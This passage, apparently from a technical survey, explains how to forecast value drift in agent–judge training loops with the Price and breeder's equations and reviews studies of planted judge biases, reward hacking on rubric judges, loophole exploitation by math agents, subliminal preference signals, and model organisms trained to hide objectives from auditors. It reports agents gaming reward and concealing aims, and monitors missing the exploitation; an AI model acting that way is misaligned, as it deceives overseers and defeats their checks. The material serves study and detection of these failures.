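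The forecast needs two measurements besides the value score. *Spread* is the standard deviation of the value scores among the six candidates for a prompt. *Agreement* is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. The researcher averages both over all the prompts in a round. If the agent takes the $50 in all six candidates, spread is zero, and no judge can push the agent toward gambling by choosing among them. If the judge's preferences are unrelated to gambling, agreement is zero, and gambling is about as common in the kept answers as in the discarded ones.

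The insecure-code score is a weaker measure than the gambling score because it is based on what the agent reports about its code rather than how secure the code is. The agent answers three fixed questions about its coding habits, and its frozen base model grades the answers from 0 to 1.

### From the Price equation to a forecast

The forecasting rule comes from the mathematics of breeding. In 1970 George Price published an equation for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next. With value scores $v$ as the trait, the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives is

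$$\Delta \bar{v} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, v) + \mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta v].$$

Here $w$ is an answer's weight in the next generation relative to its weight in this one, and averages 1. The first term is *selection*, the change due to some answers gaining weight. The second is *transmission*, the change between parents and their offspring.

When a judge keeps two answers of six, each kept answer has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 0. The covariance is then the average value score of the kept answers minus the average of the whole pool, a difference breeders call the *selection differential*. In the $50 example, both kept answers gamble and a third of the pool does, so the selection term is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67.

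The equation is true by definition, so it can't predict anything by itself. Gardner reports that critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner responds that the equation defines selection, and that predictions need a more specific model.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) derived the same equation for language models and checked it under GRPO. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic questions with four options, where the prompt included another person's suggested answer. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. When the suggestion was right at least half the time in training, the models followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. They did not when it was right 10% or 25% of the time, which makes sense because a suggestion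 that is right 25% of the time is no better than a guess among four options. The Price estimate of the total change came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, averaged over three seeds.

But Soubki and colleagues calculate the weights by comparing each answer's probability before and after the update, which requires the updated model. They describe the equation as accounting and say that a forecast requires a *closure*, an extra assumption that connects one step to the next.

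The breeder's equation provides a closure. Suppose that, on average, value scores rise in a straight line with the judge's marks. An answer whose mark is one standard deviation above the pool's average will then have a value score that is $\rho\sigma$ above average, where $\rho$ is agreement and $\sigma$ is spread. If the marks of the kept answers are on average $i$ standard deviations above the pool's, then

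$$\bar{v}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{v}_{\text{pool}} \approx i\,\rho\,\sigma.$$

The multiplier $i$ is the *selection intensity*. Crop breeders use the same product to estimate progress per cycle, with the accuracy of selection in place of agreement, as in the crop improvement article *In pursuit of a better world*.

The other assumption concerns training. Breeders multiply the selection differential by heritability, the share of the parents' advantage that appears in the offspring. In the 100-prompt example from earlier, the kept answers gambled 12 points more often than the pool and the agent's rate rose by 10 points, so the equivalent share is 0.83. *Value Dynamics* sets it to 1, which means that the agent's next value score should equal the average of the answers it trained on:

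$$v_{t+1} \approx v_t + i\,\rho\,\sigma.$$

This leaves nothing to fit to the data, which makes the rule easier to test.

### How many answers the judge keeps

*Value Dynamics* leaves out the intensity $i$ and multiplies only spread by agreement. This makes little difference because keeping two of six gives an intensity close to 1. If the marks follow a normal distribution, the best of six is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second best 0.64, so the intensity is their average, 0.95. Measured against the standard deviation within each pool of six, it is 1.00 or 1.10, depending on whether the formula divides by five or six.

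*Optimization of family sizes in sets of crosses* (Okoye, Frisch and Herzog, 2026) uses this kind of calculation to plan barley breeding, where each cross may also produce few candidates. The usual shortcut assumes a very large population and gives 1.09 for keeping the top third, which is too high for a pool of six.

The simple product does not work for other pool sizes. The table uses a spread of 0.30 and an agreement of 0.20, so the simple product gives a predicted rise of 6 points for every pool size.

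| Answers kept | Selection intensity | Forecast rise in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 0.56 | 3.4 |
| 2 of 6 | 0.95 | 5.7 |
| 4 of 16 | 1.20 | 7.2 |
| 1 of 6 | 1.27 | 7.6 |
| 1 of 16 | 1.77 | 10.6 |

If a larger experiment keeps one answer out of every sixteen, the value should move almost twice as far per round as the simple product predicts. An experimenter who left out the selection intensity could easily attribute the difference to model size.

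Real marks may not follow a normal distribution, so the intensity is better calculated from the marks themselves. In the $50 example, the six marks are evenly spaced, and the two kept answers average 1.17 standard deviations above the mean. The straight-line assumption is still crude for a yes-or-no value in a single pool, so the rule is only useful as an average over many prompts. In this pool, agreement is 0.83 and spread is 0.47, so the formula gives a differential of 0.46, but the true one is 0.67.

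### Why a value moves early and then levels off

Suppose an agent chooses the gamble with probability 0.60 on every prompt, and the judge's agreement stays at 0.40. The table applies the simple product for four rounds, recalculating the spread each time (figures are rounded).

| Round | Share gambling before | Spread | Spread × agreement | Share gambling after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
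| 2 | 0.77 | 0.34 | 0.13 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.91 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The judge prefers gambles as strongly in round four as in round one, but by round four 87% of the pools consist of six gambles, so in those pools it can't select anything else. A forecast that held the spread at 0.43 would predict a rise of 0.17 every round and exceed the top of the scale in the third.

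Drift also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that gambled only 10% of the time would change slowly at first and take its largest steps in the middle of the scale. An agent that never gambled would not start, because selection can't amplify a behaviour that no candidate shows. Likewise, an agent learns to exploit a loophole in its reward only if it sometimes finds it.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a version of this for an idealised loop. A curator picks one of $K$ samples, with a probability proportional to $e^{r}$ for a sample with reward $r$, and the next model learns the distribution of picked samples perfectly. In every round

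$$\mathbb{E}_{p_{t+1}}\big[e^{r}\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{p_t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{p_t}[e^{r}]}{e^{r_*}},$$

where $p_t$ is the model's distribution in round $t$ and $r_*$ is the highest reward within its reach. So the expected reward rises at least in proportion to its variance, and they show that the variance then shrinks to zero.

They also prove that the loop converges to the starting model's own distribution, restricted to the samples with the highest reward. The share of answers that express a value therefore need not end at 0 or 1. If 70% of the answers that the judge scores highest are gambles, the agent's share of gambles should level off at 0.70. The candidates would still differ in their attitude to risk, but the judge would score them equally, so agreement would be zero.

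There is some evidence of the same pattern under GRPO. In a second experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model on mathematics word problems and tracked 15 internal features. Features that correlated positively with reward at the start generally became more active, and negatively correlated ones less active. Both levelled off after around three to five of the 20 updates, though the model's accuracy kept improving. The features were unlabelled, so the result concerns the shape of the curve and not drift in any particular value.

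### How well the forecasts did

*Value Dynamics* reports several tests of varying strength. The first evaluates the rule that the next value equals the average of the answers the judge kept. Over 340 rounds, the rule had a mean absolute error of 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.128 for assuming no change. The improvement is real but modest, and the rule has a large advantage because it uses the judge's actual selections. The test mostly confirms that SFT on a few selected answers moves a model toward them on new prompts.

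The second test checks the selection term. Over 367 rounds, the product of spread and agreement explained 80% of the variance in the difference between the kept answers and the pool. Some of this fit is expected, because the judge's scores determine both the agreement and which answers are kept, but the result does show that the straight-line assumption is good enough for these pools.

The third is the most important because it forecasts the whole run. The researcher measured spread, agreement and the composition of the pool in round one, held those numbers fixed and applied the rule repeatedly. The average error in the final value was 0.118, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change. The error grew slowly, from 0.100 one round ahead to 0.130 four rounds ahead.

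The average error of the no-change assumption is the average distance that the runs moved. That distance was 0.31 after one round and 0.43 after four, so most of the movement came in the first round. Because the runs moved so far, "no change" was an easy baseline to beat. A harder baseline would be the guess that the value goes all the way to whichever end of the scale the judge favours in round one. If that guess did nearly as well, the size of the spread and agreement would add little beyond the sign.

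Runs will also scatter around any single predicted value. Even a judge that is indifferent to risk will keep slightly too many gambles in some rounds and too few in others. With 200 kept answers and a true rate of 33%, chance alone moves the kept share by about 3.3 percentage points per round. Population geneticists call this random movement "drift", whereas value drift means a change with a direction. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) analyses the random kind in text that models repeatedly copy. A variant that is neither favoured nor disfavoured has no expected trend, but chance eventually makes it universal or extinct, and its probability of becoming universal equals its current share. In a long enough loop, an agent that starts by gambling 33% of the time could therefore end up always or never gambling, even if the judge is indifferent to risk.

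*Value Dynamics* adds noise at three points: the measurement of the value, the judge's picks and the effect of training. With this noise, the simulated runs resembled the real ones, changing direction 1.22 times per run compared with 1.20 in the real runs. Their final values had a standard deviation of 0.387, compared with 0.370. The predicted 80% bands contained 89% of the real final values, so they were somewhat too wide. However, the researcher set the size of the noise from the errors in these same experiments, so the match shows that the model is consistent with these runs, but new runs would test the bands better.

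### Changing the outcome

If spread and agreement really drive the change, then altering either should alter the result. The researcher tried one intervention on each.

In one run, the candidates had become so alike that the value was stuck. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the value began to move in the direction the judge favoured. In another run, the agent had moved close to the top of the risk scale under a base-model judge. The researcher replaced this judge with a rule that always prefers the least risky answers, which sets agreement to −1, and the value came back down.

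The second result is less obvious than it looks, because an agent near the top of the scale produces few cautious answers to select. If it gambles 90% of the time, over half of its pools contain no cautious answer, so even a perfectly opposed judge would lower the rate only to 71% in the first round. The rate would fall to 28% in the second round and almost to zero in the third, so an experiment that stopped after one round would underestimate the intervention's effect.

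The researcher ran each intervention only once. Both results fit the theory, but single runs can't show how often the method would work.

### When agreement changes

Most of the remaining forecast error comes from changes in agreement after the first round. In one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, these changes were large enough to send some runs up and others down, which a forecast that holds agreement fixed can't predict.

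Agreement can change even with a frozen judge, because it depends on the answers as well as the judge. If the judge in the gambling example was rewarding arithmetic rather than gambling itself, agreement stays positive only while the answers that gamble include more arithmetic. After a round of training, the agent may also do arithmetic when it takes the $50, so the judge no longer favours the gamble. In another run, the first few kept answers might happen to include careful calculations in favour of the $50, and agreement would turn negative.

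Suppose two runs start at 0.50 with an agreement of +0.05. From round two, agreement is +0.30 in one run and −0.30 in the other, and by the end of that round the runs are at about 0.66 and 0.39. The fixed forecast for both is 0.54. The first-round measurement could hardly have helped predict the split, because with 100 prompts the standard error of agreement is about 0.045, so +0.05 is barely distinguishable from zero.

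*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. When some curators act against users' interests, the reward users care about still rises in any round where it correlates positively with the reward that drives selection. Otherwise it may oscillate. The correlation is calculated over the current model's outputs, so it may be positive in round one but not in round three.

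The practical remedy is to measure agreement in every round and run extra seeds for conditions where it starts near zero. For those conditions, the right forecast may be that runs will split into high and low groups, and an average would not describe any of them.

### What a forecast adds to an experiment

If a 4-billion-parameter agent drifts to 0.98 and a larger one to 0.70, an experimenter without a forecast has no clear way to relate the two results. The larger agent might have resisted the judge, or its candidates might have been less varied. A forecasting rule gives the experimenter a prediction for the larger run that the result could prove wrong.

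The first step in testing that claim takes fairly little compute, because spread and agreement require only sampled answers and the judge's scores. The experimenter can measure both on a large model before training it. If the numbers matched the first row of the worked example, the forecast would be 0.98 after three rounds. The experimenter would record this forecast, along with the result that would count against it. Given the average errors so far, one run that ended at 0.85 would not be enough evidence against the claim, but an average below 0.80 over several seeds would be hard to attribute to forecast error.

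A failed forecast also points to the step that failed. If the kept answers differed from the pool by much more or less than the rule predicted, the problem is in the selection term. If the judge kept the expected answers but the agent didn't move to match them, the problem is in the training. The second failure is quite likely with DPO or GRPO, because they also train on the rejected answers, which the *Value Dynamics* rule ignores.

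*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) offers another way to predict drift under DPO. It used differences in the model's internal activations, computed from the preference data alone, to predict how the values of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct would change. The predictions had a rank correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes. This method indicates which values will move most, whereas the breeder's equation estimates how far one chosen value will move. An experiment with DPO could use the method to choose its panel of values and then test whether some version of the equation still holds. So far the evidence for the equation comes from two values, two models of at most 7 billion parameters, and short loops. Errors in agreement have more time to build up in longer loops.

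## Planting a known bias in the judge or the agent

Agreement shows that a judge's marks rise with a value, but not why. In the $50 example, agreement is 0.83 whether the judge favours gambling itself or the arithmetic that came with it. To study how a judge's preference affects an agent, an experimenter can use a *planted bias*, a preference whose content and strength the experimenter chooses, so that its effect on the agent has a known cause. The bias can go into the judge or the agent. *Value Dynamics* planted a taste for risk in the agent.

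The simplest way to plant a bias in a judge is to add a bonus, such as extra marks for every answer that takes the $50. In the example pool, half a mark changes nothing under SFT, because answers 5 and 2 still score highest. With two extra marks, answer 1 replaces answer 2. With four, the judge keeps answers 1 and 4, which both take the money. Under GRPO, even half a mark raises the advantage of answer 1, from +0.29 to +0.44.

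Over many answers, the strength of selection depends on how the marks vary with the feature that earns the bonus. Let $p$ be the share of answers with the feature and $\alpha$ the marks that the judge gives for the feature itself. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in the rest of the mark between answers with the feature and answers without it. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\text{mark}, \text{feature}) = p(1-p)(\alpha + \Delta).$$

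The feature spreads when $\alpha + \Delta$ is positive, so a bonus works only if it exceeds any loss in quality that comes with the feature. As before, selection is weak while the feature is rare, because $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. Only the sum of $\alpha$ and $\Delta$ affects the loop. In the $50 pool the sum is 3 marks, since the gambles average 8.5 and the other answers 5.5, but the marks don't show how much of that difference is due to the judge's taste for gambling.

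### Controls

The most basic control is a *neutral judge*, the same judge without the planted bias. If gambling rises from 33% to 43% under the neutral judge and from 33% to 55% under the biased one, the bias accounts for 12 points of the 22-point rise.

Another control is to reverse the bias. Suppose gambling rises by 12 points when the judge rewards it and falls by 4 when the judge penalises it by the same amount. If the bias works equally well in both directions, its direction accounts for a shift of 8 points (half the difference between the two results), and training raises gambling by 4 points (their average) in either case. If the judge scores only the planted feature, the experimenter can reverse the bias by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. If the judge also scores quality, the experimenter should reverse only the bonus for the planted feature, because swapping the answers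 would train the agent to write badly.

Testing the planted bias at several strengths is better than testing it at one, because if the bias causes the drift, a stronger bias should move the agent further or sooner. Testing only a strong bias also wouldn't show whether a weak one, of the kind an ordinary judge might have, would matter.

At least one planted bias should be unrelated to quality, so that $\Delta$ is close to zero. The experimenter can check this before training by comparing the neutral judge's marks for the agent's answers with and without the feature. To measure $\alpha$ in an ordinary judge, the experimenter can write matched pairs of answers that differ only in the feature and see which the judge prefers.

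### A bonus on top of a clean score

The environment in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which its designers call CHERRL, plants biases as a bonus. A clean judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a written rubric. A second judge looks only for the planted feature. The training reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{unbiased}} + \alpha \cdot b,$$

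where $b$ is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. In the main runs $\alpha$ was 0.5, or half of the entire quality scale. Both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the agent was the much smaller Qwen3-4B, trained with GRPO.

CHERRL records the two scores separately, so the experimenter can see whether the reward is rising because answers are better or because they trigger the bonus. This depends on the clean score being reasonable. When two of the designers marked answers from 24 training steps, the clean judge's scores differed from theirs by 0.095 on average.

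The designers planted one of four biases in each run. The biases rewarded particular words (lexical), a fixed three-part structure (format), warm or polite closing phrases (tone), and claims that the answer was good (self-praise). They tested each bias on VerInstruct, a dataset of tasks with detailed instructions, and on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations.

The researchers dated the start of exploitation to the first step at which the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the planted feature had both reached their thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations of thresholds and reported the most common result, along with the full range.

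| Dataset | Bias | Odds ratio | Start of exploitation (step) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | – | None | – |
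| HealthBench | Format | – | None | – |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good answers and in poor ones during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means it appeared more often in poor answers, so $\Delta$ was probably negative. Within each dataset, exploitation began later when the odds ratio was lower. This fits the covariance formula, because a bonus has to make up for poor quality before the feature can spread. But the evidence comes from only six runs, and the features also differed in other ways, such as how common they were at the start. The designers think the two remaining biases were not exploited because the agent hardly ever produced the feature.

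Exploitation began sooner when the bonus was larger. On HealthBench, the agent began exploiting the lexical bias at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 91 with 0.5 and at step 70 with 1.0. For the format bias on VerInstruct, the corresponding steps were 316, 301 and 262. Once exploitation had begun, a larger bonus did little to speed up the spread of the format, whose share rose from 20% to 30% in about 140 steps at every bonus size. This may be because the format was hard for the agent to produce. When asked for it outright, Qwen3-4B produced it in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other three features.

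The runs with a neutral judge were essential for measuring the harm, because the tone bias looks harmless when its agent is compared only with the starting model. The starting model scored 42.8 on the HealthBench test, and the agent trained with the tone bias scored 43.2. An agent trained without any planted bias reached 47.4, so the tone bias removed nearly all of the possible gain. The self-praise bias was worse, with a score of 36.1.

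Known starting points are also useful for testing detectors. CHERRL tested several detectors on the training logs without the separate scores. The best, an AI agent that could compare many checkpoints, missed the starting step by 20 steps on average. Two simpler monitors, which read a few samples of the agent's reasoning at fixed intervals, detected nothing in three of the six runs.

### Flaws that a judge already has

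Ordinary judges have flaws that nobody planted. For example, language models that check mathematics answers sometimes accept text that contains no solution. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of empty answer to find out which of these flaws an agent would exploit first.

Their prediction rests on *exposure*, which is how often the agent produces a flaw multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. With $N$ answers per training step,

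$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \mathrm{FPR},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of the agent's answers that show the flaw, and FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of these that the judge accepts. In one run with 256 answers per step, the agent produced one flaw in 2.1% of its answers, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. That gives about 3.3 rewarded flaws per step. The judge accepted another flaw 90% of the time, but the agent produced it in only 0.6% of answers, for an exposure of about 1.4. An audit of the judge alone would pick out the second flaw as the greater danger. The agent exploited the first, starting at step 60.

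The 1.5-billion-parameter agent almost never produced these flaws unprompted. Lyu and colleagues found only 19 cases in 174,760 answers, so they planted the flaws by fine-tuning the agent on its own correct answers, with some replaced by flawed ones. Each flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these rates across three seeds so that every flaw appeared at every rate. This broke any natural link between what the agent tended to write and what the judges accepted.

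Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. Exposure identified the first exploited flaw in all 12, compared with 6 for the judge's false-positive rate alone and 2 for the agent's habit alone. Exploitation also occurred in all three runs with planted habits that were matched to controls, and in none of the three control runs without them. The effect of dose was in the same direction, but the evidence for it was weaker (p = 0.056).

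A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether agents would exploit it. Agents exploited one judge in all three runs on hard problems, even though it classified 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly. They exploited another, which classified 93.3% correctly, in only one of three runs because it accepted the empty answers less often.

The agents exploited the judges only on hard problems, because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are accepted. If the judge accepts only one answer in a group of eight, and that answer is empty, the empty answer gets an advantage of +2.65. If the problem is easy and the judge accepts six of the eight, an accepted empty answer gets only +0.58. Across the vulnerable judges, the average advantage early in training was 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. An experimenter who tested a judge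 only with easy prompts could wrongly conclude that its flaws don't matter.

This also shows what exposure leaves out. A flaw gains ground only if the judge accepts it more often than the agent's other answers. Lyu and colleagues' second score takes this into account by replacing the false-positive rate with its excess over the judge's average acceptance rate $q_0$:

$$\frac{\hat{p}\,(\mathrm{FPR} - q_0)}{\sqrt{q_0(1-q_0)}}.$$

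For a rare flaw, this is the covariance formula above divided by the standard deviation of the marks. It gave the same first flaws as exposure did, and it better separated the flaws that agents exploited from those they didn't.

The strongest tests are those for which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training. In six runs they planted two flaws, in a combined 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose them so that exposure and one of its two components gave different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. In four other runs they made one flaw impossible to exploit, and in three of these exposure correctly predicted which flaw the agent exploited first. In the fourth, the judge accepted answers with the predicted flaw only slightly more often than the average answer (30% against 26%), and the flaw never spread.

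Exposure does not predict what happens later in a run. In six runs, a second flaw spread after the first, and each time the judge accepted the second flaw more often than the first. Once most answers in a group show the first flaw, only a flaw with a higher acceptance rate still gets a positive advantage. In an agent–judge loop, the value that drifts in the first few rounds may therefore not be the one that dominates at the end.

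### A bias that does not show in the answers

In all these experiments, the agent's answers visibly contain the feature that the judge rewards. Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) removed this feature from the answers in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*. Their agent, Qwen 2.5 7B, had no planted bias and only continued sequences of numbers. The judge was a second copy of the same model, told that it loved a certain animal.

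The agent wrote five continuations $c$ for each prompt $x$. The judge scored each one by how much more probable it became under the animal-loving instruction than under a neutral one:

$$\Delta s = \log p(c \mid x, \text{loves cats}) - \log p(c \mid x, \text{neutral}).$$

The highest-scoring continuation became the preferred answer, and the lowest-scoring one became the rejected answer. After training on these pairs, the agent answered multiple-choice questions about its favourite animal, choosing from five. The table gives the shift in its preference for the judge's animal. The DPO columns compare the trained agent with a control agent, and the two difference columns compare agents trained on original and reversed labels.

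| Judge's animal | DPO, original labels | DPO, reversed labels | DPO difference | SFT difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | +5.47 | −7.87 | 13.34 | 1.22 |
| Lion | +9.51 | −3.73 | 13.24 | 2.26 |
| Panda | +0.29 | −1.07 | 1.36 | 1.35 |

For cats and lions, DPO moved the agent toward the judge's favourite, and reversing the labels moved it away. The reversed-label agent is a better comparison than the control because it trained on exactly the same pairs as the original agent. The control agent differs from both in more than the absence of a bias. When both instructions are neutral, every score is zero, so Magistrali and colleagues had to build the control pairs by a different rule, preferring the more probable sequences.

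The result for pandas is weak. With DPO, on 52% of the questions, the agent trained on the original labels gave "panda" a higher probability than the agent trained on reversed labels did, compared with 50% expected by chance. The figures were 82% for cats and 96% for lions. The reported margins of error reflect only the number of questions, so they don't show how much the results would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

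For all three animals, a second round of judging and training strengthened the effect under SFT but weakened it under DPO, where the difference for cats fell from 13.34 to 8.24.

This is a problem for the forecasting rule in *Value Dynamics*. A sequence of numbers contains nothing about cats, so every candidate would have the same value score, the spread would be zero, and the rule would predict no change. In the Price equation, the change came entirely from transmission, probably because the judge and the agent were copies of one model. Training the model on sequences that become more probable when it is told to love cats may push its weights slightly toward that preference.

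Most loops are less exposed to this effect because their judges give written marks or verdicts. Magistrali and colleagues tried a judge that chose between two sequences by naming one. With an ordinary model as the judge, the effect went in the opposite direction. The agent trained on the original labels favoured the judge's animal more than the agent trained on reversed labels did on none of the questions for cats, 12% for lions and 34% for pandas. A judge that had also been fine-tuned to love the animal produced the expected effect for lions (84%) and pandas (62%), but not for cats (2%). The clear results therefore depend on access to the judge's internal probabilities, and are most relevant to loops in which a model judges its own copies and the score comes from those probabilities.

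### A bias in the agent that the judge does not share

A judge can also amplify a bias that it doesn't have. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) planted a bias in the agent that appeared only in its better answers. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that, when a prompt contained a certain common phrase, about half of its answers were helpful and safe but kept mentioning "AI", while the rest were unhelpful or harmful and didn't mention it.

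GPT-4.1, standing in for human annotators, ranked four answers to each prompt by helpfulness and harmlessness. In matched pairs with similar content, it preferred the answer without the keyword "AI" in 79.4% of cases. But among the agent's answers, the ones with the keyword were usually better. In 41.21% of the training pairs, the preferred answer contained the keyword and the rejected one didn't, while the reverse was true of only 0.12%. People made similar choices in a survey of 993 prompts, where the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

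Before training, 19.4% of the agent's answers contained the keyword. After training with either DPO or reinforcement learning against a reward model built from the rankings, all of them did. Only about a fifth of the prompts in the dataset contain the trigger phrase, so the keyword had spread from answers to the prompts that originally triggered it to answers to all the others.

The reward model had itself learned to favour the keyword, which might have explained the result. To rule this out, Hahm and colleagues had four existing reward models, none of which had seen the agent's answers, each pick the best of several answers without training the agent further. In matched pairs, all four favoured answers without the keyword, yet the share of selected answers that contained it still rose as the number of candidates grew.

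Skywork-Reward, one of these models, shows why. In the matched pairs, it scored answers with the keyword 3.2 on average and answers without it 7.7, so the keyword itself lowered the score by 4.5 points ($\alpha$ was about −4.5 in the notation above). Among the agent's own answers, however, the averages were −6.3 with the keyword and −37.4 without it, so $\alpha + \Delta$ was about +31.

Hahm and colleagues then varied the link between bias and quality. When answers with the keyword were only slightly better, picking the best of 16 answers raised the keyword's share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When the two kinds of answer were about equally good, the share didn't rise. They tested this only by selecting among answers, not by training the agent, but the formula also predicts no rise when $\Delta$ is zero and $\alpha$ is slightly negative.

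Drift toward a value does not show that the judge favours it. If an agent gambles more after ten rounds, the experimenter can test the judge on pairs of cautious and risky answers that are equally well argued. If the judge shows no preference, the cause is more likely to be something else that accompanies gambling in the agent's own answers. The experimenter can also keep the judge and replace the agent with one whose cautious and risky answers are equally good. If the drift disappears, replacing the judge would have been the wrong remedy.

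Fixing the reward model may not help much either. Hahm and colleagues tried three designs meant to resist such false associations. With one, the keyword still spread to every answer. With the other two, it reached at most 59% and 67% of answers, but the agent's answers also improved much less. We don't yet know how often bias and quality become linked this way during ordinary training.

### Whether planted biases are too crude

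A common objection to this work is that planted biases are cruder than natural ones. A real judge's preferences are mixed together and depend on context, whereas CHERRL gives a fixed bonus for a single feature. A habit planted in an agent usually comes from brief training on one topic, which may affect the model in ways that ordinary training doesn't.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) provides good evidence for the second concern. It examined 33 model organisms built from models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each one's internal activations with those of the original model on the first few words of random web text. The differences often revealed the topic of the fine-tuning, even though the text was unrelated. For example, an agent trained to prefer risky investments showed traces of words such as "stocks" and "investments".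 So a planted preference for risk may partly be a general tendency to bring up finance, and a loop could amplify that tendency instead of the preference.

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data removed most of these traces, although it sometimes weakened the planted behaviour too. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) could still identify the topic by comparing the probabilities that the original and fine-tuned models gave to each next word, even when the training data contained twice as much unrelated text as planted material. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes two tests for this problem, which an experimenter can run before starting the loop. A classifier should be unable to tell the organism's reasoning from the original model's, and the organism's activations should not reveal what it was trained to do.

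Lyu and colleagues' study answers part of the objection, because its judges' flaws were natural. The formula for a planted bonus also described which of those flaws would spread. But the agent's habits were planted, so the study doesn't show how a natural habit would behave.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) shows that a planted objective need not be obvious. The model had a hidden aim of exploiting errors in reward models, with 52 such biases for auditors to find, and the researchers also trained it to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three of them found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). Kocher and colleagues note that not every team succeeded even after tens of hours of work.

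Some of the techniques in that study took the model out of its usual role as an assistant. One had it write the user's next message, and another had it continue plain text outside any conversation. A model that has learned to hide something when it answers as an assistant may reveal it in these settings. Agent–judge experiments could use the same techniques to check whether an agent has lost a value or only stopped expressing it in its answers.

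How easily auditors can find a planted behaviour depends heavily on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret political loyalties. They taught some models through documents describing the behaviour and others through example conversations, then used two methods to train the models not to confess. An AI auditor identified the behaviour in 51.3% of attempts on the easiest group, which had learned from documents, and 22.2% on the hardest, which had learned from conversations and received stronger training against confession. An agent–judge experiment should therefore plant the same bias in at least two ways. If the value drifts after one and not the other, the planting method is part of the cause.

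An experimenter can test fairly directly whether a loop responds to planted and natural biases in the same way. They would first use matched pairs to find a natural bias in an ordinary judge and measure its strength, which is likely to be far below CHERRL's bonus of half the quality scale. They would then plant a bonus of the same strength, for the same feature, in a judge without that bias. If both judges move the agent by similar amounts over several seeds, the planted bias is a fair substitute. If the natural bias has a much larger effect, the ordinary judge probably also rewards related features that the bonus missed.

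## Ground truth that the loop cannot influence

A judge's own marks won't show the harm its bias does, whether that bias is planted or natural. The loop selects answers for high marks, so the average mark rises both when the answers improve and when the agent has only learned to match the judge's bias. For example, Wang's judge accepted more of the smaller agent's answers even as fewer of them were correct.

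The gambling score avoids this problem because counting coin tosses doesn't require a judge. But the count shows only that the agent gambles more, not whether the people it advises would want that or whether its reasons are sound.

The experimenter therefore needs *ground truth*, a measure of what people wanted that never enters the reward. It can come from questions with checkable answers, from human raters, or from a *gold evaluator*, a stronger or separately trained model that stands in for human raters. The *proxy–gold gap* is the training judge's score for the agent's answers minus the ground-truth score for the same answers, with both on the same scale.

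### Checkable answers

In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered grade-school math problems and judged its own answers without seeing the correct ones. A separate check compared each final number with the correct one, and its results were not used in training. After two rounds of DPO, the judge accepted 94% of the test answers, up from 72%, but only 20% were correct, compared with 21% before training.

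The final gap is 74 points, but 51 of those existed before the first round, so training added only about 23. An experimenter who measured the gap only at the end would attribute all of it to the loop, although most of it came from a judge that was too generous from the start.

The size of the gap also depends on how often the agent is wrong. If $a$ is the agent's accuracy, FPR the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and FNR the share of correct answers that it rejects, then

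$$\text{gap} = (1-a)\,\mathrm{FPR} - a\,\mathrm{FNR} \;\leq\; 1-a.$$

A judge can overrate only wrong answers, so when an agent is usually right, the judge's score can't exceed the agent's true accuracy by much. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the agent answer without working through the problem, and the gap between score and accuracy reached 74 points. When the agent could reason first, it started at 84% accuracy, which limits the gap to 16 points, and the measured gap was about 9. The 74-point gap is therefore best read as a stress test.

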